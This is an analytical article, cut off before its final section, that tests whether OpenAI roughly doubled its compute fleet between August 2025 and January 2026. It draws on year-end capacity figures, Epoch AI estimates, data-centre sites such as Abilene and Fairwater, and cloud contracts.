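# Sam Altman's August 2025 pledge to double OpenAI's compute fleet in five months

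## What Altman said, and what would count as doubling

On 12 August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted on X about how the company would allocate its computing capacity. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and also sells developers access to its models through an API, which lets them run the models in their own products. The company had released GPT-5 five days earlier, and demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Altman ranked the competing uses of that capacity and added that OpenAI was roughly doubling its compute fleet over the next five months. The fleet is all the AI chips that OpenAI can use for research, for training models and for serving them to users. OpenAI rents nearly all of these chips from cloud companies.

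The copy of the post in the newsletter Generative AI Art (2025) carries the time 1:20 a.m. on 12 August. That fits Universal Time, in which case it was still the evening of 11 August in San Francisco. The Stack, a technology news site, printed Altman's four priorities, which run in this order:

1. Existing subscribers to ChatGPT get more total usage than they had before GPT-5.
2. API demand comes next, up to the capacity OpenAI has already allocated to it and the commitments it has made to customers. Altman put the room for growth here at about 30%.
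3. The free tier of ChatGPT gets better.
4. New API demand comes last.

The pledge is in the fourth item, where Altman wrote "We are ~doubling our compute fleet over the next 5 months (!)" and said he expected the situation to improve as a result. He was therefore primarily addressing the developers who were last in line, and giving them a reason to wait.

Two days earlier, in posts that Dataconomy (2025) reproduced, Altman had promised to explain three trade-offs: ChatGPT against the API, existing users against new ones, and research against product. His list covers the first two but not research. Research and training use the same fleet, so doubling its size would not necessarily have doubled the capacity for customers. However, according to Axios' *Sam Altman*, he told reporters at a dinner he held on 14 August that most of what OpenAI was then building was for inference, the running of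 finished models to answer queries.

### The shortage behind the post

OpenAI was short of chips before it released GPT-5. Earlier in 2025, a surge in demand for its image generator had forced the company to borrow capacity from research and slow down some features, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman needs 100 million AI GPUs worth $3 trillion for his vision* (2025). On 2 August, with GPT-5 still unreleased, Altman warned users to expect "capacity crunches" in a post that appears in TechRadar's *Sam Altman hints at ChatGPT-5 delays and posts about ‘capacity crunches’* (2025).

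The launch of GPT-5 changed how people used ChatGPT. Some models, known as reasoning models, work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer; NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, describes them as applying computing power during inference to handle complex queries. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users had to pick such a model from a menu, and few did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented GPT-5 as a single system, open to all users, that decides when to respond quickly and when to think for longer. By 10 August, Altman wrote, the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, from 7% to 24%. The software developer Willison (2025) remarked on how few people had ever used the old menu to choose a better model. Around the same time, Altman spoke of a "severe capacity challenge",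 which VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* quoted.

Reasoning takes more compute because a language model writes its output one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), and each token requires another round of computing. Intermediate text that the user may never see takes as much compute per token as the answer. AI News (2025), a daily digest of posts by people in the field, reported an early test by the developer Jerry Liu in which GPT-5 used four to five times as many tokens as the older GPT-4.1 on the same image prompts. A later issue of AI News (2025) reported a coding benchmark on which gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, produced about ten times as many output tokens at its high reasoning setting as at its low one.

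If a reasoning answer takes ten times the tokens of an ordinary one, and the share of answers that use reasoning equals the share of users who do, then the rise from 7% to 24% increases the average compute per Plus user's answer by a factor of roughly 1.9, with no new users. This surely overstates the change, since it treats someone who tried reasoning once in a day as if all their answers that day used it. But it shows how a model launch could use up a large part of a fleet within a week.

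Demand from developers rose at the same time. On 8 August, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that API traffic had about doubled over the previous 24 hours. At the dinner six days later, he said it had doubled in 48 hours and that computing capacity was now the limit. Kevin Weil, another OpenAI executive, reported a peak of 2 billion tokens a minute within hours of the launch, according to AI News. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had better models it lacked the capacity to offer.

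All of this comes from OpenAI executives, who were also defending very large spending plans at the time. The shortage is still believable, because the company was turning away business it wanted. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the supply of computing power the company's greatest challenge in an August interview, which eWeek covered in *OpenAI Can’t Get Enough Compute Even With $1B Revenue in July*.

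### How to measure a fleet

The simplest measure is a count of chips, but chips differ in speed. The Nvidia Blackwell chips that OpenAI began to receive in 2025 have about two and a half times the rated speed of an H100, which belongs to the previous generation, Hopper. Blackwell also does more computing per watt. A count in H100-equivalents adjusts for speed by weighting each chip by its rated speed, with one H100 counted as 1. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses this unit to estimate the capacity that OpenAI and four other developers use for research, training and inference combined.

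Companies more often describe compute in terms of electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW), because the power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. In July 2025, OpenAI announced plans for over 5 GW of data centres to run over 2 million chips, or about 400,000 chips per gigawatt. A power figure may refer to IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or to facility power, which is larger because it covers the whole site, including cooling. Comparing an IT figure for August with a facility figure for January would therefore overstate the growth.

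Those 5 GW were mostly contracted capacity, meaning capacity that a company has ordered or a supplier has promised, much of it not yet built. Operating capacity is equipment that is installed, powered and usable now. OpenAI had far more contracted than operating capacity in 2025, and press reports of deals usually gave the contracted number.

Renting also makes the fleet's growth harder to measure. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses. Its suppliers in August 2025 included Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Even its flagship site at Abilene, Texas, operates on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. A company that rents can quickly enlarge its fleet without new construction by leasing chips that another customer has given up, and its fleet can shrink when a lease runs out. The number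 of data centres opened in those five months is therefore only an indirect guide to the fleet's growth.

### What Altman left out

Altman did not give the fleet's starting size. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, immediately noted the omission and wrote to OpenAI to ask for the figure, but its article includes no reply.

Altman also didn't give a unit, and whether the fleet doubled can depend on which one is used. If a fleet of 100 H100s gains 40 Blackwell chips, each two and a half times as fast, the number of chips grows by 40% but capacity in H100-equivalents doubles. If it gains 100 Blackwell chips instead, the number of chips doubles and the rated computing speed rises to three and a half times the original. Growth in power falls in between, since a Blackwell chip draws more electricity than an H100 but does more computing per watt. OpenAI could therefore double its H100-equivalents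 by buying far fewer new chips than it would need to double its chip count.

It is also unclear whose chips count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products, and when GPT-5 launched, it moved all users of its assistant, Copilot, to the new model. "Our compute fleet" most naturally excludes the machines Microsoft uses for this, because OpenAI cannot use them for its own purposes. But Altman did not specify, and including them would make the starting fleet larger, so doubling it would take more new chips.

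Finally there is the "~". An ordinary reader would probably accept growth of 1.8 times as roughly doubling and would probably not accept 1.5.

### The test and the arithmetic

On the plainest reading, Altman's statement was true if OpenAI had about twice as much operating capacity around 12 January 2026 as on 12 August 2025. Contracts signed in between do not count, because Altman offered the doubling as the reason the shortage should ease, and only working chips can ease a shortage.

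The statement reads more as a report on a programme already under way than as a forecast. Altman used the present tense, "we are", and a company that expects a large block of chips in January has usually ordered them, and found a building and a power supply for them, well before August. According to an OpenAI announcement of 22 July 2025, reproduced in *GPT-5*, a web page that logs news about the model, Oracle had started delivering Blackwell racks in June and OpenAI was already running early work on them. The racks were for Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced in January. Altman therefore knew a good deal about what was coming, but he could not know whether suppliers would deliver on time, which is most of the risk in a promise with a five-month deadline.

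A doubling in five months is fast even for this industry. It equals growth of about 15% a month, which would multiply the fleet by 2^(12/5), or about 5.3, in a year. The approximate sign leaves a wide range, because 1.8 times in five months corresponds to 4.1 times a year and 2.2 times to 6.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* relates that OpenAI later reported capacity of 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. That is roughly a tripling each year, or about 1.6 times in five months if growth is steady. Altman was promising faster growth than the company's own trend, at least if he meant power.

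Most published capacity figures are for the end of a calendar year, twelve days before the deadline. A fleet that grew steadily and doubled by 12 January would have been about 1.9 times its August size on 31 December, so the difference in dates matters little.

### Two other statements from the same summer

On 20 July 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would have "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of the year. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work.) Windows Central and Tom's Guide's *Why OpenAI wants 100 million GPUs* (2025) both embed the post with its date. Halving the million to estimate an August fleet of about half a million chips would assume the doubling that the estimate should help to test. Altman's number was also a target for December, and "brought online" could mean every chip OpenAI had ever switched on or only those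 still in use. He did not say how many of the million would be Blackwell chips, so we can't convert the number into computing speed either.

A second set of numbers circulated in mid-August as a claim by OpenAI staff. Generative AI Art's *OpenAI's compute power grows 15x for GPT-5* said the company had added more than 60 new clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one) and more than 200,000 GPUs in 60 days, and had increased its computing 15-fold since 2024. The newsletter names no employee as the source, and it describes the numbers inconsistently. It dates the 15-fold growth "since 2024" in one place and entirely within 2025 in another, and it gives the 200,000 GPUs once as an addition and once as the total behind GPT-5. The better reading is that OpenAI added 200,000 GPUs, but the newsletter doesn't say how many it had before, or how much computing the 15-fold increase started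 from.

Still, an addition of known size allows a check on whether the pledge was plausible. At 200,000 chips every 60 days, OpenAI would have added about 510,000 in the 153 days from 12 August to 12 January, enough to double any fleet of up to that size. A fleet that started at that size would have grown to just over a million chips, close to Altman's July target. The match is encouraging, but it depends on a second-hand number, a pace that OpenAI may have reached only in the rush before a launch, and a starting size chosen to produce the match.

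## Capacity figures and the estimates built on them

The best evidence on the size of OpenAI's fleet is the company's own annual figures, which roughly triple each year: 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Friar (2026) published them in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* on 18 January 2026, six days after Altman's five months ended. She argued that revenue had risen in step with compute, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

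Friar did not say which month the figures referred to or whether they measured IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats them as year-end values and, most likely, as IT power. OpenAI's chart, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), supports the year-end reading. Its bars show "ending" gigawatts for each year, and the last is labeled "2025E", where the E presumably stands for estimate. The evidence for IT power is less direct. Technology companies usually quote IT power, and if the 1.9 GW included cooling, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

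The estimate seems to have held up. In an April 2026 memo to investors, OpenAI again gave its 2025 capacity as 1.9 GW, three times the previous year's, and put its rival Anthropic at 1.4 GW, according to the business news site Quartz. OpenAI had had three months to revise its figure and had no reason to understate it in a memo meant to show its lead. The fleet was therefore probably close to 1.9 GW at the end of Altman's five months, but its size in August is much harder to establish.

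### The conflict over the starting point

Two reports from September 2025 gave OpenAI's earlier capacity as 230 MW but dated that figure a year apart. Goldman (2025), in *I met Sam Altman in Texas*, relayed a note that Altman had sent to staff that week, first reported by the journalist Alex Heath. Altman wrote that OpenAI had started the year at "around" 230 MW and was on track to leave 2025 "north of 2GW of operational capacity". Four days later Gardizy (2025), in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, a newsletter from The Information, dated the 230 MW to the start of 2024 and, citing a person with knowledge of the plan, reported that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with about 2.4 GW.

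The date matters because a fleet that went from 0.23 GW to 2 GW within 2025 would have grown almost ninefold in a year, a faster average pace than doubling in five months.

The Information's date, the start of 2024, is almost certainly right. A capacity of 230 MW then rounds to Friar's 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, whereas 230 MW at the start of 2025 is well under half of her 0.6 GW for the end of 2024. OpenAI's spending also supports the earlier date. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts of IT power per H100, 230 MW is enough for about 158,000 chips. Even if OpenAI had rented that many all year, it would have paid nearly $5 per chip per hour, in a year when the price of a one-year H100 rental fell to the low $2s. Altman may have written the wrong year in his note, or someone may have copied it wrongly. He may also have been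 counting something narrower than the whole fleet, although nothing in the reported text suggests it.

Friar's figure of 1.9 GW is about a fifth below the 2.4 GW that The Information reported as the expected capacity for the end of 2025. Some chips may have arrived late. The two figures could also describe the same fleet, with 1.9 GW as its IT power and 2.4 GW as its total draw. The ratio between them is 1.26, and Epoch AI assumes that a site's total draw can be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power.

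### The test in power

No figure is available for August 2025, so the growth factors below are calculated from the year-end figures. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published these growth factors.

By 12 August, 61% of the year had passed. If the fleet grew by the same percentage every day, it had reached 0.6 × (1.9/0.6)^0.61, or about 1.22 GW, by that date. At the same rate, it would have reached 1.97 GW by 12 January. The table compares this path with three others.

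| Path through 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 12 January 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady percentage growth from 0.6 to 1.9 GW (Friar) | 1.22 GW | 1.97 GW | 1.6 times |
| Straight line from 0.6 to 1.9 GW (Friar) | 1.40 GW | 1.94 GW | 1.4 times |
| Steady percentage growth from 0.6 to 2.4 GW (Friar's start, the reported plan's end) | 1.40 GW | 2.51 GW | 1.8 times |
| Steady percentage growth from 0.23 to 2 GW (Altman's staff note) | 0.87 GW | 2.15 GW | 2.5 times |

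Only the staff note's figures give a full doubling, and their starting point is very probably wrong. Friar's figures fall short of a doubling even after allowing for rounding. If the fleet grew from 0.55 GW to 1.95 GW, the five-month factor at a constant growth rate would be only 1.7. It also matters little whether her figures are for 31 December or another date, as long as she used the same date each year, because a constant growth rate gives the same factor over any five months.

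The fleet may not have grown steadily; Friar wrote that "growth does not move in a perfectly smooth line". For power to have doubled by 12 January, the fleet in August must have been about 0.97 to 0.99 GW. OpenAI would then have added under 0.4 GW in roughly the first seven months of 2025 and nearly 1 GW in the next five, at almost four times the monthly pace. About 70% of the year's growth would have come in its last 20 weeks. If the fleet grew by a factor of 1.8 instead, which still counts as roughly doubling, that share would be a little over 60%.

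Some evidence suggests that growth did come late. Epoch AI notes that overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of the GB200, an early Blackwell product, for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received the machines. CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, cut its installation time for new hardware from about three months to weeks by late 2025. Both would make growth faster in the second half of the year than in the first.

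Two other pieces of evidence suggest the fleet was already too large in August. The first is a claim, reported second-hand, that OpenAI added more than 200,000 GPUs in the 60 days around the launch of GPT-5. That many chips draw 0.29 GW if they are all Hopper and 0.42 GW if they are all Blackwell. Either amount would account for most or all of the growth that a doubling allows before 12 August, so OpenAI would have added almost nothing between January and early June.

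The second estimate uses revenue. Friar argued that revenue "directly tracks available compute". Her year-end figures fit this, with about $6 billion in annualised revenue at 0.6 GW and over $20 billion at 1.9 GW, or close to 0.1 GW per billion dollars. OpenAI took in about $1 billion in July 2025, or $12 billion at an annual rate, which at that ratio corresponds to between 1.1 and 1.2 GW. This estimate is crude because the ratio comes from year-end figures and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, which bring in no revenue directly. Still, it is close to the steady-growth figure and above what a doubling allows.

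An August fleet of about 1.2 GW would also explain why Altman pledged to double it, because OpenAI reportedly planned to have 2.4 GW by the end of the year. If so, he described the plan accurately in August and the company then fell short of it. The explanation fails if the 2.4 GW was facility power, because the plan would then have been for about 1.9 GW of IT power.

### From power to computing speed

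Power is a poor guide to computing speed when a company is switching to more efficient chips, as OpenAI was in 2025. Epoch AI converts Friar's figures into H100-equivalents in five steps:

1. It starts from 1,900 MW and allows for rounding of up to 50 MW in either direction.
2. It adjusts for what the figure might mean. There is a 90% chance in the model that Friar gave IT power and a 10% chance that she gave facility power, in which case Epoch AI divides by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. A further adjustment allows for errors in OpenAI's own total. The result is a central estimate of 1,950 MW of IT power.
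3. It divides the power among types of chip. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so chips stay in the fleet for years, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix that Nvidia was selling. It allows a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to operation.
4. It turns power into numbers of chips. With a share of the server and other IT equipment included, an H100 takes about 1,453 watts and a GB200 about 2,090.
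5. It counts each GB200 as 2.53 H100s.

On these numbers, a megawatt supports about 688 H100-equivalents of Hopper chips or about 1,210 of Blackwell.

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the plausible range for each uncertain input, and takes the median result as its estimate. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The estimate is 384,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 (90% interval 276,000 to 485,000) and 1.74 million for the end of 2025 (1.25 million to 2.19 million).

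The third step is the most open to question. OpenAI, one of the largest users of Nvidia chips, may have received Blackwell chips earlier or later than the average customer. Epoch AI's central case has about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, with Blackwell supplying over 60% of the computing speed. That mix implies a fleet of roughly 1.1 million chips, which would just about meet Altman's July target of "well over 1 million GPUs". This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because the chip count comes from the same power figure.

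OpenAI's spending provides a better check. Press reports put its spending on cloud compute at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From these annual totals, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides it by the going price of a chip-hour to get 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 estimate is within 6% of the one based on power, which is good evidence that the 1.9 GW figure was about right and referred to IT power.

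If growth was steady over the year, the power-based estimates imply that computing speed rose by a factor of 1.9 between 12 August and 12 January, and the spending-based estimates imply a factor of 1.6. Nearly all of the difference comes from the starting figures. Epoch AI trusts the power model more because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity for both 2024 and 2025, whereas the spending model derives a year-end rate from annual totals. Pairing the low end of the power model's interval for 2024 with the high end for 2025 gives a factor of 2.4, and the opposite pairing gives 1.5. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since some errors would push both years' estimates in the same direction.

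### How the unit can decide the answer

These factors of 1.9 and 1.6 assume that computing speed grew smoothly. The other approach is to assume that power grew steadily and work out which chips OpenAI added. On that assumption, OpenAI added about 0.76 GW between the two dates.

If every chip OpenAI added after 12 August was Blackwell, which no source confirms, the extra 0.76 GW would have supplied about 915,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting these from Epoch AI's year-end estimate of 1.83 million leaves a fleet of about 0.92 million H100-equivalents on 12 August. Computing speed would then have doubled, while power grew by a factor of only 1.6 and the number of chips by a factor of only about 1.5.

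The assumption that all the added power went to Blackwell chips is plausible but generous. Nvidia had been selling Blackwell since about the end of 2024, so most newly built capacity in late 2025 probably used it, but OpenAI could also have leased used Hopper chips. If a quarter of the added power went to Hopper, the growth in speed falls to about 1.8 times. How the power grew over time matters more than the mix of chips, because if it grew in a straight line, even an all-Blackwell expansion would yield only 1.6 times the speed.

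Altman's other statements suggest that he was measuring compute by power rather than speed, at least by the autumn. Goldman reports that in September, at the Stargate site in Abilene, he told her that companies like OpenAI no longer bother to count GPUs and measure their fleets in gigawatts. His staff note of the same week also used megawatts and gigawatts. But he had been counting GPUs as recently as July, and the August post was about relieving a shortage, for which speed matters more than electricity.

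Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's figures probably leave out Microsoft's machines, and that these could equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Including them would not change the growth factor if their capacity grew at the same rate as OpenAI's. If their capacity was a quarter of OpenAI's in August and did not grow, including it would lower the steady factor for power from 1.6 to 1.5.

### The unpublished prospectus

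OpenAI may already have given regulators better figures. On 8 June 2026 it confidentially filed paperwork for a share offering, which keeps the contents private while regulators review them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In September, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company would not go public that year. By 1 December, it expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). There is no sign that the prospectus has become public.

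An OpenAI prospectus could well contain capacity figures. SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 gave the combined capacity of its two main AI data centres as about 1 GW. A figure from OpenAI for 30 June or 30 September 2025 would narrow the range for August far more than any calculation from year-end totals.

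## Data-centre sites and cloud contracts

Doubling the fleet in the five months to 12 January 2026 required almost 1 GW of new IT power, and growing at the year's average rate required about three-quarters of that. Either way, the new chips needed buildings, substations and cooling plant, which outsiders can find in overhead images and permit records. The known sites that opened in those months and that OpenAI probably used add up to at most about 0.6 GW.

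### Abilene

The best-documented site is Stargate's campus at Abilene. Crusoe built it, and Oracle owns the chips. Construction began in June 2024. In March 2025 Crusoe (2025) expected to power up the first two of eight buildings, totalling more than 200 MW, in the first half of the year. The first racks arrived in June, and on 30 September Crusoe announced that the first phase was running.

That phase consists of two buildings, and RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* described both as live. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) said both were probably fully operational by 26 September. Epoch AI has since revised this in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, its running record of the site, which dates Building 1 to September, with 103 MW of IT power, and Building 2 to 24 December, bringing the total to 206 MW. The September satellite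 image shows trucks and construction equipment around Building 2, and a Texas regulatory filing gave 24 December as the expected completion date for four data halls.

Both dates for Building 2 fall before Altman's deadline, so the count is the same whichever date is used. Abilene added about 0.2 GW during the five months, minus the power its early racks were already drawing in August.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute arrives at such figures:

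1. Analysts count the cooling units outside a building or on its roof. At Abilene these are chillers with 24 fans each. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
2. They multiply that by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat that does not come from the computing equipment. The result is IT power.
3. They multiply IT power by a further factor to get facility power. The default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.
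4. They compare the result with permits for generators and turbines, with company statements and, where they know it, with the number of chips.

For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. That estimate is consistent with the chip count. Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 GB200 chips, which would draw about 104 MW at Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts each. Across all sites, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

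The method is weaker on dates, because a building can look complete from above for months before its chips are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power, with four buildings in operation. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there. Epoch AI corrected its estimate, and its *Changelog* records that only the first two buildings were running, with about 300 MW of facility power. The institute moved the start date of the next two from 1 April to late May. Oracle's figure also gives an upper limit for January, since Abilene is unlikely to have had more capacity then than in April.

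A page in Epoch AI's satellite viewer seems to contradict this. It lists Abilene at 412 MW for an image from June 2025, when Building 1 was still under construction. But the accompanying text describes Buildings 5 to 8 as roofed, which matches Epoch AI's site record for 28 July 2026, so the page pairs an old image with a much later capacity figure.

Cold weather in Abilene's first winter disrupted the liquid cooling and forced buildings offline for several days, according to Tom's Hardware. The newsletter PowerStack dates the weather to January 2026. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, citing The Information, reports outages lasting days at a time and faults in the power equipment as well. Oracle called reports of problems at the site "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*.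 If the buildings were down on 12 January itself, their 0.2 GW was installed but not usable that day, though it would be harsh to count a short outage against a claim about the size of the fleet.

The campus has since grown fourfold. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings totalling 618 MW, and Epoch AI estimates that all eight, totalling 824 MW, were running by 1 November.

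### Microsoft, CoreWeave and the rest

Abilene's 0.2 GW is between a fifth and just over a quarter of the capacity OpenAI needed to add. Most of the growth must therefore have come from other rented sites.

The largest known candidate is Microsoft's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates its first two buildings to 14 October 2025, with 321 MW of IT power, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms that the site began operating that month. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would be one of its biggest customers. Microsoft probably uses the site too, and the split between the two companies is unknown. A sister site in Wisconsin, which OpenAI also probably uses, opened too late for the pledge. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives its first day of operation as 16 April 2026.

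Microsoft's expansion extended beyond Atlanta. Channel Dive reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors the company had added nearly 1 GW of capacity between October and December. That total covers all of Microsoft's customers and its own products. On the same call, finance chief Amy Hood said demand still exceeded supply, so OpenAI was competing for the new machines.

CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported about 590 MW of active power at the end of September, up 120 MW in three months. The company added about 260 MW more by the end of the year, according to Verdict. These figures cover all of CoreWeave's customers, not just OpenAI. The site most clearly linked to OpenAI is in Denton, Texas, and it grew from 8 MW in May to 67 MW on 31 December, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

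Several smaller CoreWeave sites might serve OpenAI, but Epoch AI labels that link speculative. Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch's data lists a 42 MW building in Norway that opened in July 2025, just before Altman's post, and a 28 MW building in Dalton, Georgia, dated February 2026. The Dalton building's completion was announced about four months before that date, so it may have been running by January. OpenAI had also begun renting from Google by the summer of 2025, and Oracle has data centres outside Abilene. The table omits both because it lacks dated megawatt figures for them.

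| Site | IT power added in the five months | H100-equivalents added | OpenAI's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | up to 206 MW | 255,000 | Confirmed |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 321 MW | 388,000 | Likely, shared with Microsoft |
| Denton | about 59 MW | 57,000 | Likely |
| Total | up to 586 MW | 700,000 | |

Even if OpenAI had all of the Atlanta site, these sites would supply only about 60% of the power needed for a doubling, or a little over 40% if it had half. They could have provided a larger share of the computing speed, up to three-quarters of the roughly 915,000 H100-equivalents that a doubling required.

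A 0.4 GW gap is not evidence against the doubling. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%), and it often cannot tell who uses a site. Microsoft and CoreWeave together added over 1.2 GW in the last quarter of 2025, so they could easily have supplied the missing capacity. But some older leases may have ended in the same months, which would widen the gap.

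The timing of the known additions supports Altman's case more than their total does. Doubling the fleet's power required most of the year's growth to come after 12 August, and the known additions did come late. Atlanta opened in October, Abilene's second building probably opened in December, and CoreWeave added more than twice as much power in the fourth quarter as in the third. The additions came late partly because Abilene was delayed. If Crusoe had met its original schedule, both buildings would have been running by the end of June, and their 206 MW would have enlarged the August fleet that OpenAI had to double.

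### Delays at the end of 2025

Other delays pushed capacity past the deadline. CoreWeave said on its November earnings call that an outside data-centre developer was behind schedule and that the affected customer had accepted later delivery. The delay left equipment unused, and CoreWeave's construction in progress (infrastructure not yet in service) grew by $2.8 billion in the third quarter to $6.9 billion.

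The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI site is in Denton, where bad weather had delayed the developer Core Scientific's conversion of a bitcoin mine. Citing internal CoreWeave messages seen by The Information, it reports that Denton had received only a few racks by November. By the end of December, more than 16,000 GPUs were in place, and CoreWeave had brought over 2,000 of them online in a single day.

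If the 16,000 chips were Blackwells, they would draw about 33 MW, half of Epoch AI's figure of 67 MW for the same date. The most likely reason for the gap is that 67 MW is the power Core Scientific could bill CoreWeave for, and CoreWeave was still installing chips in the halls. Denton reached 131 MW by 2 March 2026. The delay therefore probably left OpenAI with 60 to 100 MW less on the day of Altman's deadline than it would otherwise have had, or up to a tenth of what doubling the fleet required.

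On 24 November, Anissa Gardizy wrote in The Information that data-centre builders had been telling her for months that many gigawatt-size projects across the industry were running late. But most of OpenAI's projects of that size were not due until well after January, so delays to them had little effect on the fleet Altman was describing.

### The contracts of the same months

OpenAI was signing contracts for tens of gigawatts of capacity while suppliers were bringing hundreds of megawatts into operation. Almost none of the contracted capacity could have counted toward the pledge by January.

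| Announced in 2025 | Agreement | Size | First capacity due | Could it count by 12 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Oracle, beyond the original Abilene campus | up to 4.5 GW | Late 2026 | No |
| 22 September | Nvidia, letter of intent | up to 10 GW | Second half of 2026 | No |
| 23 September | Five new Stargate sites | Takes Stargate's plans to nearly 7 GW | Late 2026 | No |
| 6 October | AMD, a rival chipmaker | 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | No |
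| 28 October | Microsoft cloud services | $250 billion | No date given | Possibly |
| 3 November | Amazon cloud services | $38 billion over seven years | At once, all by the end of 2026 | In part |

OpenAI's data-centre agreements overlap, so adding up their sizes would count some capacity twice. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reports that three of the five new sites belong to the Oracle deal, which is worth more than $300 billion over five years. Nvidia's letter of intent covered chips and money for data centres that had not yet been built.

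Construction on the earliest of the five sites began in the third quarter of 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that every Stargate site in the United States except Abilene had zero operating capacity. The developer of the Shackelford County site in Texas planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, and Oracle would then have to install the chips.

Amazon's contract is the exception because it gave OpenAI access to existing data centres. The announcement didn't state the capacity in gigawatts, but the price allows a rough estimate. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged around 1.2 GW, or about $14 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, $38 billion over seven years pays for about 0.4 GW. If Amazon added that capacity at an even pace from November 2025 to the end of 2026, less than 0.1 GW was available by 12 January 2026.

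In a post on 29 October, Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about 30 GW, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*). This capacity is nearly 16 times the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of the year.

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had already passed its goal of having "secured" 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. A signed contract is enough for capacity to count as secured. The 3 GW is unlikely to have all been in operation, because that would have been more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the start of the year, and Oracle had said only a week earlier that Abilene was running at 200 MW.

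FutureSearch's 2026 forecast, *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have*, projects 2.2 GW in operation at the end of 2027, but it counts only Stargate sites and omits the capacity OpenAI already rents. The total includes 1.2 GW at Abilene, the first phases of a few other Stargate sites, and small contributions from the United Arab Emirates and Argentina. The cautious estimates for those sites are reasonable, since large data centres usually take 18 to 36 months to build.

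But OpenAI already had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, nearly nine-tenths of it outside Abilene, so the forecast of 2.2 GW implies growth of only 0.3 GW in two years. Abilene alone added about 0.6 GW of IT power between January and November 2026. Unless OpenAI gave up substantial capacity elsewhere, its fleet passed 2.2 GW more than a year before the forecast's date. FutureSearch did say it was uncertain whether to count capacity hosted by Microsoft and CoreWeave.

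## What happened to users and developers

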